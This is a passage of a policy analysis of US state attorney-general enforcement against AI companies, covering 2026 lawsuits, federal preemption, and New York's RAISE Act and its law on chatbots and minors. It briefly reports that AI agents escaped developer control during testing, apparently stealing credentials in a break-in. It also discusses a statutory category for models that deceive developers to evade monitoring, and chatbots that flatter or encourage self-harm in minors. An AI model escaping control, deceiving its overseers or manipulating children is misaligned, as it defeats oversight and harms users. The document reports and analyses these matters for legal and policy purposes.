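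Florida had attributed OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit", and Paxton uses the same phrase in the extracts published in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Both states also start their account of the company's growth from a valuation of about $17 billion. Once one state has published a complaint, another can adapt it in a few weeks. This makes lawsuits easy to start and helps to explain how they spread without a specialist unit coordinating them.

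Politics may also have played a part in Texas. Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton was running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Paxton's successor as attorney general will inherit the case and may care less about it.

California's suit drew more on an investigation than the others did. Its Democratic AG, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. He relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

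His most striking allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of an incident. If not, it is evidence that the company kept something back, and Arizona's fifth claim lacks such evidence.

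Bonta is asking the court to end the alleged practices and nuisance, order the return of profits, and make each of the two OpenAI entities he sued pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said that since July it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The comparison with October is the best argument for investing in investigators. Eight states copied one another's text and sued on mostly public evidence. California asked questions first, and within seven weeks it had a figure that outsiders could not have found. An office with its own technical staff should be able to obtain such information more often.

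### Companies other than OpenAI

Eleven of the 12 states sued OpenAI, and Kentucky sued Character.AI. Judging by the lawsuits alone, the wave looks more like a campaign against one company than a general crackdown on AI.

Other state actions show a wider range of targets. On 14 October, the same day as the eight lawsuits, 40 AGs from both parties, including James, filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says they wanted any buyer to protect children and users' private conversations. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the AGs of 41 states and the District of Columbia have also opposed the planned sale of user data. Earlier in the year, a bipartisan coalition demanded that Musk's xAI stop its chatbot Grok from producing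 sexual images of children and of people who had not consented.

The Illinois announcement also complicates the claim that the wave began in 2026. Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a wrongful death suit in 2024, and they found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The Texas health care settlement also dates from 2024. Investigations were therefore under way at least a year before Kentucky sued. AGs then started to sue in 2026, and nine of the 12 suits came in October.

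There is much less evidence of enforcement against deployers, companies that use AI systems built by others. The clearest examples are James's Instacart investigation and Bonta's pricing sweep, and neither has yet led to a publicly reported lawsuit. Connecticut's memorandum warns deployers to take care when using AI in commercial decisions, and three of Buchalter's four types of case would apply to them at least as easily as to OpenAI. Still, a retailer with a customer service chatbot has good reason to think that AGs focused on other companies in 2026.

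### Mostly Republican plaintiffs

Ten of the 12 AGs who sued are Republicans, including seven of the eight who sued on 14 October. Adding the 15 AGs in the August inquiry strengthens the pattern. Zweifel-Keegan sees a continuing trend of Republican AGs suing technology platforms, especially over children.

This fits badly with the law firms' main explanation, federal retreat, which is a more plausible motive for Bonta than for the AGs of Idaho or West Virginia. (In AI, federal regulators had not withdrawn completely either. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day as the eight suits.)

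It also limits what we can infer about other states from the ASSET unit. James is a Democrat who has fought the Trump administration for years, so Nebraska's Republican attorney general is unlikely to be influenced by how she organizes her office. He has already sued OpenAI, and with shared counsel he did not need a team like hers. Kentucky also had outside help, from the private law firm Motley Rice, which signed its complaint. New York's specialists could build cases for smaller offices to join, but private lawyers already offer those offices a similar service.

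The party split is easy to exaggerate. In 2023, 42 AGs sued Meta, far more than have sued OpenAI, and dozens are taking part in the June investigation. Many Democratic AGs may prefer to finish investigating before they decide whether to sue. If so, some of them will decide in 2027, and more Democratic states will sue.

### Untested in court

Almost all of these suits depend mainly on general consumer law, which supports Buchalter's argument that a state can investigate and sue an AI company without an AI statute. It is not yet clear whether a state can win. The suits are all less than a year old, and courts have apparently not yet decided whether the old laws cover the alleged conduct. Meta's settlement shows that a state can obtain a great deal of money with this theory, but it does not require a judge in Arizona to accept the same theory against a chatbot.

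Consumer law works best where a company sold something to the public and described it falsely. It works less well for an accident in a laboratory, which is why the claims about the Hugging Face break-in need such elaborate legal arguments. An AG would have a simpler case under a law that required companies to report such incidents, as New York's RAISE Act will from January. She would have to show that the company was required to report an incident and didn't. The wave could begin without AI statutes, but investigations of how developers test their models may depend more on them.

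The number of new cases could also fall even if the states keep winning settlements. Eleven states have already sued OpenAI and can't open that case again. Growth in 2027 would have to come from investigations of other companies, or from states, such as New York, that are investigating OpenAI but have not yet sued it.

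## The view that federal action and thin resources will limit the states

The federal government could keep the number of state AI investigations in 2027 below what the law firms expect, either by overriding the state laws that AGs enforce or by taking over the cases. Staffing is another limit, because the AGs who sued in 2026 now have to litigate those cases with the lawyers they have. At least 11 states will also get a new AG after the November elections, and some of the new AGs will have other priorities.

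Federal action is the most serious of these threats and the easiest to exaggerate. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would mostly affect statutes written specifically for AI, but AGs brought nearly all of their 2026 lawsuits under older, more general laws.

### What the executive order can do

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Its text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hands out these jobs:

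- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States on the list lose part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
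- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a bill to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

None of this cancels a state law. The order's text does not ban states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop describes it that way. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute or when an agency makes a valid rule under power Congress gave it. A president's order only directs how agencies use the powers they already have. Courts can also strike down state laws that violate the Constitution, which is why the order depends so much on litigation.

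Much of the plan also depends on the Commerce Department's list, which was due by 11 March 2026. It was still not public when the Justice Department joined its first case in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The broadband penalty applies only to states on the list, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline starts only when the list comes out.

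Federal grants could put more direct pressure on enforcement. The order tells agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that sign a binding agreement not to enforce the AI laws in question while they receive the money. A state short of cash might accept. But a state agency applying for a grant may not be able to make that promise for a separately elected AG.

New York has particular reason to worry about the order, which singles out laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The RAISE Act is mainly a disclosure law, so the administration could easily put it in that group. But the order bars the White House's draft bill from preempting state child safety laws, and most of the 2026 lawsuits center on children.

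### The Justice Department's record in court

The Department of Justice's memo to all staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), is dated 9 January. Since then, the department has apparently not filed its own case against a state AI law, but it has supported two lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI.

The first case concerned a Colorado law against discrimination by automated tools in areas such as hiring. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring developers to discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal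 attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

Colorado's legislature had repealed the provision by July, according to Stateline. The repeal is probably the best evidence for the view that federal pressure will hold the states back, because Colorado acted before any court ruled that it had to. But federal pressure was not the only cause, since Proskauer notes that legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law.

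The second case went better for the state. In July, xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for "nudifying" pictures of people and carries penalties of up to $500,000. The law makes a platform liable even if it did not know what its users were doing. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August arguing that the law went further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continues, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that the state could start imposing fines.

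Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department as well as xAI. That is slightly unfair, because the department had not taken a side on whether to block the law. The ruling is a weak guide to how the RAISE Act would fare in court, because xAI did not dispute Minnesota's interest in stopping these images, while an AI developer would dispute New York's right to make it publish its safety practices.

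Even unsuccessful challenges use a state's resources. The defendant in the Minnesota case is the state's AG, Keith Ellison, and the lawyers he assigns to defend the law are unavailable for investigations. James would face the same problem if a developer challenged the RAISE Act in January. Jenner & Block thought the department's support for xAI might encourage more lawsuits of this kind.

### The FTC's theory of preemption

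In July the FTC (2026) proposed the policy statement that the order had demanded. The agency argues that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal. It also argues that federal law overrides a state law requiring such steering, to the extent that the two conflict.

This could in principle give a company an answer to an AG's demands. A lender accused of using a discriminatory AI model might say that the changes the state wanted would make the model less accurate, and that federal law forbids them. But Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the statement is guidance, not a rule, so a court could reject it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The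 privacy group EPIC (2026) also denied that the agency had this power, and argued that obeying a consumer protection law does not deceive anyone.

The critics' argument seems stronger. The theory also hardly applies to the 2026 lawsuits. Arizona, for example, alleges that ChatGPT was unsafe and that OpenAI misdescribed it, and an order to fix either problem would not make the chatbot less truthful.

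### What the Great American AI Act would displace

Congress could limit the states in ways the president can't. The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. In return, it would limit what the states can do.

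The key provision is section 121 of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which would bar states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. "Development" covers what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The section would not preempt state laws of general applicability, remedies under the common law (law made by judges), or laws on what happens once a model is in use.

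The effect on an AG's main legal tools would be roughly as follows:

| State law | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws such as the RAISE Act | A federal version replaces them, and AGs can help enforce it |
| California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data | The state can no longer enforce it |
| Rules for AI products in use, such as limits on chatbots for children | No change |
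| General consumer protection law | No change |
| Negligence, public nuisance and other common-law claims | No change |

The first two rows follow the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which names the RAISE Act among the laws that the bill would "federalize". New York might contest part of this claim. If a released model causes an accident, for example, the state could argue that a duty to report the accident applies after deployment and therefore remains in force.

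Almost all of the 2026 lawsuits would survive preemption under the draft. Arizona's claims about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers rely on a general law and concern a product that people already use, so the draft protects them on both grounds. The claims about the Hugging Face break-in are more vulnerable, because the agents were experimental and OpenAI was still testing them. But they too rest on general consumer law, and section 121 preempts laws, not particular uses of a law. OpenAI's best argument would probably be against the remedy, because a court order that halted advanced AI testing would look a lot like state regulation of development, whatever statute it was based on.

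Law firms have read the draft similarly. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) called the draft's preemption "important but limited" and warned companies not to assume it would remove the complexity of state law.

The draft could still weaken New York's consumer law indirectly, by giving frontier developers more federal rules to cite under section 349's compliance defence.

### Who would control the cases

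Under the draft, AGs would lose their own frontier safety laws but could help enforce the federal one. They could opt in to receive the audit reports on large developers, which would help offices without technical staff. They could also sue over breaches of the audit rules, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

But the US Attorney General would take priority over the states in those cases. A state attorney general would normally have to notify the Justice Department before suing, and the department could join the case. If the department sued a company first, no state could sue that company over the same violations until the federal case ended. If a state sued first and the department followed, the state's case would stop during the federal one. It could resume only if a court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on them.

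An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a weak case and let it drag on, which would hold back all fifty states and leave them little recourse. Nothing in the draft suggests that its sponsors want this, and Trahan's office says shared enforcement means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

Developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to hire their first auditor, but section 121 sets no such delay for preemption. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, New York could lose the RAISE Act within months of the act taking effect and not see an audit report until 2028. The ASSET unit would then lose, in its first full year, the main law it was set up to enforce. The preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

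### Whether Congress will act in time

Congress seems unlikely to move that fast. StateScoop reported on 18 November that the proposal was still a discussion draft, and that its sponsors planned to revise it after public comment, formally introduce it and split it among several committees. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected it to fail in committee or in the House, and that it faced opposition from both industry and members of Congress. The proposal also competes with many other bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September.

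Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the new one. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. A Democratic majority would probably demand stronger safety rules in exchange for preemption, and Trump would have to sign the bill. The two sides could reach a deal, since a Democrat co-wrote the June draft, but one early enough to affect many investigations in 2027 would be surprising.

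AGs have also lobbied hard against losing their powers. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 AGs wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to McGuireWoods. In September 2026, 26 AGs sent another letter. The lower number is weak evidence that support is fading, because whether an AG signs depends on the letter's wording and the proposal it answers. James had already joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits. Members of Congress who vote for preemption may have to explain their vote to an AG from their own party.

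### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating AI companies while another part of the administration was attacking state AI laws. It opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which drew on reports by CBS and ABC. The news came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In mid-October, Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

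The FTC could displace some state cases. If it reached a national settlement with OpenAI that included refunds and a monitor, an AG with a small staff might reasonably decide that there was little left to win. OpenAI would tell every state still investigating that the problem was already solved. The Justice Department could have a similar effect. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that in November the department, which already had a task force to challenge state laws, created another to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

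But an FTC investigation does not stop a state from running its own, and it could easily lead to more state cases. The FTC can share documents with state law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential. Because New York's definition of an unfair practice closely follows the federal one, James could reuse much of the FTC's legal analysis. The FTC and the AGs have also joined in a settlement before, with Equifax.

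None of the 12 states that sued chatbot companies in 2026 sued Anthropic, so an FTC complaint against it would give AGs a new target, along with facts and a legal theory they could copy.

The demands seem more likely to help state cases than to replace them, at least in 2027. FTC investigations of large companies often take years, and AGs who have already sued are unlikely to wait. The main exception would be a quick federal settlement with light terms, though even that could provoke AGs who thought it too weak.

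### How many people work on AI

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI specialists in AGs' offices, including New York's.

A November survey of state chief information officers offers only indirect evidence about AGs' resources. StateScoop reports that 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and that 75 percent named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. But these officials run the computer systems that state agencies use, and the survey asked them about governing their own governments' AI. A state could have too few staff for that work and still have a dozen lawyers in the AG's office investigating AI companies. At most, the survey suggests that states find it hard to pay for AI expertise, which would affect an AG who wanted to hire engineers.

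The stronger argument about resources is that the cases AGs have already started will take up their staff's time. Eleven states are suing OpenAI, which can afford to contest every motion. In 2027 their lawyers will have to answer its attempts to dismiss the cases, demand its internal documents, and read them. A small office that has never handled an AI case could spend the whole year on its OpenAI suit. Filing took a few weeks because the states could share text, but much of the later work is harder to share when the cases are in separate state courts.

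Private lawyers, like the firm that Kentucky hired, can make up for some of the shortage of staff. However, firms that take a share of the winnings have the most reason to pursue companies that can pay a large settlement. They would have little interest in a regional clinic with a misleading chatbot. If AGs come to depend on these firms, the shortage may reduce the total number of cases less than it keeps them focused on a few rich developers.

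### Waiting for visible harm

Marcela Robledo, a lawyer at Cleary Gottlieb, has predicted that regulators may act mainly after visible harm occurs. If she is right, the number of investigations in 2027 will depend more on what goes wrong than on how many people attorneys general hire.

Events in 2026 mostly fit this prediction. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI followed a mass shooting, and the inquiry by 15 Republican AGs followed the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC's demands also concerned safety incidents. James's Instacart investigation is a partial exception, since shoppers had no obvious way to tell that they were paying more than others.

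The prediction is a weak argument that states will open few investigations in 2027, though, because it would have been equally true in 2026, when enough went wrong for 12 states to sue. It does suggest that the increase could be uneven, with few new investigations for months and then a dozen after one bad incident. It also implies that companies whose AI causes diffuse or hidden harm, such as a lender with a slightly biased loan model, have less to fear in 2027 than the law firms' alerts suggest.

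The RAISE Act could weaken this pattern in New York. Once developers have to report safety incidents, the state will learn about some problems before the public does, and an attorney general who receives a worrying report can investigate without waiting for a victim.

### Who will hold office in January

New York was among the states that voted for an attorney general in November. James announced the ASSET unit two weeks after the election and was already hiring for it, and StateScoop's account of the launch mentions no handover. She will probably still be in charge when the RAISE Act takes effect, so the election gives little reason to expect less from New York.

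The outlook is less certain in other states. Nine of the 12 states that sued chatbot companies in 2026 also had AG elections in November: Arizona, Arkansas, California, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and Texas. The AGs of the other three, Montana, West Virginia and Kentucky, were not on the ballot. Texas will have a new AG because Ken Paxton ran for the Senate instead.

A lawsuit filed by one AG continues under the next unless the new AG decides to end it, because the state is the plaintiff. Few politicians would want to explain dropping a case about chatbots and suicidal teenagers. Investigations are easier to drop because the public often does not know they exist. A change of AG is therefore more likely to reduce the number of new cases than to end those already in court.

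New AGs also need time to appoint senior staff, learn which investigations are open, and agree on a budget with the legislature. Some will not open a major AI investigation of their own until the summer. In the 11 offices that had open seats, the first half of 2027 could easily be slower than the end of 2026, even if the new AGs campaigned on AI and mean to keep their promises.

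## What New York's AI laws let the unit do in 2027

The 12 states that sued chatbot companies in 2026 mostly did so without AI statutes. New laws will therefore lead to new cases in New York only if they cover conduct that consumer law misses or make violations easier to prove. The RAISE Act extends the state's authority to how a few very large companies develop their models. A second law, on chatbots and minors, makes violations much easier to prove and covers far more companies, so it will probably produce more cases once it takes effect.

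| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The AI companion law took effect |
| 10 November 2026 | DIGIT opened registration for large frontier developers |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect, and the registration deadline passes |
| June 2027 (1 January in the bill's text) | The law on chatbots and minors takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | DIGIT's yearly reports on safety incidents begin |

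### Who the RAISE Act covers

Older summaries of the RAISE Act are unreliable because New York enacted one version in 2025 and then rewrote it. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to a JD Supra article about the earlier version, developers had to report incidents to the AG and the state's homeland security division. Alston & Bird put the maximum penalty for a first violation at $10 million. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers report incidents to DIGIT, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

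A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The company itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a bank that adapts someone else's model is very unlikely to qualify. The Act applies if the model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

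A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with almost no sales would still be large if a company with revenue above that threshold controlled it.

Revenue matters because James can seek the Act's penalties only from large developers. Smaller ones must still report incidents, publish basic information about each new model and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. James would probably have to use her general power over repeated illegal acts to enforce those duties, since the Act leaves existing remedies in place. She might need that power against large developers too, because the Act lets her sue for money but does not mention injunctions.

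### Registration and safety frameworks

From 1 January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. EconoTimes reported that the filing portal opened on 10 November, which gave companies just over seven weeks to file. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Every company must also name three people who will answer questions from DIGIT or other government bodies, so the ASSET unit will have contacts at each company.

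Registration probably won't give the unit many cases. DIGIT itself can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 for a full year. James can sue a company for failing to "transmit" a document, and she could argue that this covers an unfiled statement. But the legislature gave DIGIT a specific penalty to use when companies don't file, and she has little reason to take over.

Each large developer must also publish a safety framework that describes in detail how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

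The company writes the framework, and the state can penalize the company for breaking it. If a developer promises four weeks of outside testing before every release but ships a model after two, James can sue over the broken promise without proving that two weeks was unsafe. It would be much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" testing, which presumably gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The law limits this by requiring detailed descriptions, but no court has decided how much detail is enough.

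Few large developers are likely to lack a framework in January. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a company that complies with California's law already has the documents. The transparency reports accompany each new model and, for large developers, summarize the model's risk assessments. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years, which gives investigators specific documents to subpoena.

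### The 72-hour incident report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has happened.

Without the second trigger, a company could delay the deadline by prolonging its internal review. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027, an engineer finds logs that are enough for a reasonable belief. The report is then due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the company finishes its review on 15 February and reports that morning, it is 11 days late. It can't argue that it needed to finish the review first, because the Act lets it amend the report later.

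Disputes will probably be about when the company "learned" the facts. The Act doesn't specify whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, or how strong the evidence must be. California's law gives developers 15 days, according to Alston & Bird, so they will have less time to resolve such doubts under New York's. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's limit falls to 24 hours, and the company must tell the police or another suitable authority.

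But the Act covers fewer incidents than its short deadline might suggest. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
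- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under these definitions. Published accounts describe stolen credentials but no injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state would have to rely on the fourth kind of incident. OpenAI could answer that its agents were in a test, and the state could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if the state won that argument, it would still need to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the more than 80 incidents in California's lawsuit might fall outside the Act for similar reasons.

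This makes it less likely that the RAISE Act will produce many investigations into laboratory accidents. The framework may give James a better way to investigate them, because it must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. After an escape, she could ask whether the company had followed its own containment rules. Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of such risks every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The first summaries could arrive by the end of March.

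### False statements

The Act bars any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

James could already sue over many false statements under general consumer law. The new ban is more useful when a developer makes a false statement to people who aren't customers. For example, a developer might falsely tell legislators that outside experts had checked whether a model could help build biological weapons. Under the ban, James wouldn't need to show that the claim affected anyone's decision to buy a subscription, or even that the model was on sale.

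The good-faith exception will make some of these cases hard to win, because much of what companies publish about catastrophic risk is prediction, and a prediction can be wrong without being dishonest. A statement about the past, such as "we completed all the tests our framework requires", is much easier to challenge because investigators can check it against the company's records.

### How DIGIT and the attorney general divide the work

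DIGIT handles registration and incident reports and writes the detailed rules. James can sue over missing or inadequate documents, late incident reports, false statements and failures to follow frameworks. This leaves a gap, because DIGIT receives the reports but James's office seeks most of the penalties.

DIGIT may pass a report to other government bodies and "shall consider" passing it to the AG, but it has no duty to do so. DIGIT's department answers to the governor, while James is independently elected. Hochul and James seem to be working together now, and a StateScoop photograph shows them side by side at a September news conference on the Act. If a future governor were friendlier to the industry, the AG might see far fewer reports.

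DIGIT is also very new. Hochul announced its first full-time hire only on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Funding should be less of a problem, because the Act makes large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. The Act sets aside none of that money for the AG, so the ASSET unit will have to compete for funds within her budget.

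DIGIT can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. It can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those it requires, if the developer sends New York a copy at the same time. That would matter if the federal government created its own reporting system without preempting the Act.

### The AI companion law already in force

New York has regulated companion chatbots since November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are not talking to a human. Hochul wrote an open letter to AI companies when the law took effect, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

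This law was in force throughout 2026, when other states were suing chatbot companies over suicide and self-harm, but New York did not sue. James may still use it, since the OpenAI records she subpoenaed in June cover minors and user engagement. New statutes don't always lead quickly to lawsuits, though, and her quick move against Instacart under the pricing law now looks less typical.

### The law on chatbots and minors

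Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 and lets James seek up to $25,000 per violation, five times the maximum under the state's general consumer law.

Sources disagree on when the law takes effect. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), gives 1 January 2027. Three news reports at the signing gave the same date: *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), and *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). Three weeks after the signing, James's office gave the date as June 2027 when it announced the ASSET unit, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*.

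Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) could not reconcile the dates, but noted that the governor had attached an approval memo to the bill that might change the January date. That seems the most likely explanation, because the legislature similarly changed the RAISE Act's start date by amending it after enactment. June is the safer assumption for a forecast, since only the AG can enforce the law and her office is using that date. But January remains the date in the statute until the legislature amends it.

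The law covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It applies to whoever provides the chatbot to the user, so a retailer that puts its own name on a licensed model is responsible for the model's responses to teenagers. Customer service, research and technical assistance bots are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. A pharmacy's bot that also helped with algebra homework would lose the exemption. A business's internal systems are exempt too.

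Some of the banned features are plainly dangerous. A chatbot may not promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, produce sexually explicit material, or encourage a child to keep their conversations secret. Other bans cover behavior that is ordinary in many products. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about feelings. It may not use anything the user disclosed about their health or personal life in a previous session, or more than twelve hours earlier.

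The age rule extends the ban to adults whose age hasn't been checked. An operator may offer these features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. An operator that checks nobody's age therefore can't lawfully offer the features to anyone in New York.

That makes violations unusually easy to investigate. An investigator could open an account, skip the age check and save the replies, and wouldn't have to show harm or intent under the basic ban. Arizona's claim about ChatGPT's flattery, by contrast, depends on evidence from inside OpenAI. If the New York office can gather its first evidence in an afternoon, it would have time to look at small operators as well as OpenAI. General consumer law has rarely led states to investigate small operators so far.

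### The complaint that the law is too vague

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that the banned behaviors were broadly worded and that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended. Brinsa (2026) relays two examples from Gluck's organization in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. In the first, a child confides in a chatbot and it answers "I'm proud of you", which a court might see as support or as illegal flattery. In the second, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be breaking the law if it uses the earlier mention of the allergy to warn the child.

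The allergy example is the stronger of the two because the ban on using old health information is quite clear and has no exception for safety. James would be very unlikely to sue over a warning that protected a child, but a cautious company might still switch off memory for every user it had not verified.

Industry groups made broader objections while the bill was before the legislature. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier draft would cover tutoring tools, coding assistants and shopping bots. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said businesses could not tell in advance whether they complied, and that a ban on encouraging children to "self-isolate" might block basic public health advice. It also wanted the age limit lowered to 13. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, has since called the law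 deeply flawed and raised free speech concerns, according to Brinsa.

The signed text addresses some of these objections but makes others stronger. It now exempts single-purpose customer service bots, one of CCIA's examples. The ban on simulating companionship, which CCIA also attacked, now appears to depend on the AG first writing regulations that identify the features it covers. But the final version bans flattery whether or not it endangers anyone, while the draft that CCIA criticized would have banned only putting flattery ahead of the user's safety.

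The sponsors have mostly defended the law's purpose rather than its wording. Assemblymember Alex Bores said legislators could no longer tell parents that they were failing to take children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. He pointed to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT. The sponsor's memo, which Brinsa describes, is clearer about the target, which is chatbots that act sad when a young user tries to leave so that the user feels guilty and stays.

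Neither reply makes clear whether "I'm proud of you" is legal. James can clarify this because the law lets her issue regulations. Her office worked closely on the bill, according to the New York State Senate, so it presumably has a view of what the terms mean. If she doesn't publish rules before June, she will have to clarify the terms through her first lawsuits. She would be wise to begin with suicide or sexual content, where a judge is least likely to find the law unclear. A first case about flattery would invite a constitutional challenge that could tie up the unit for a year.

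### The unit's other statutes

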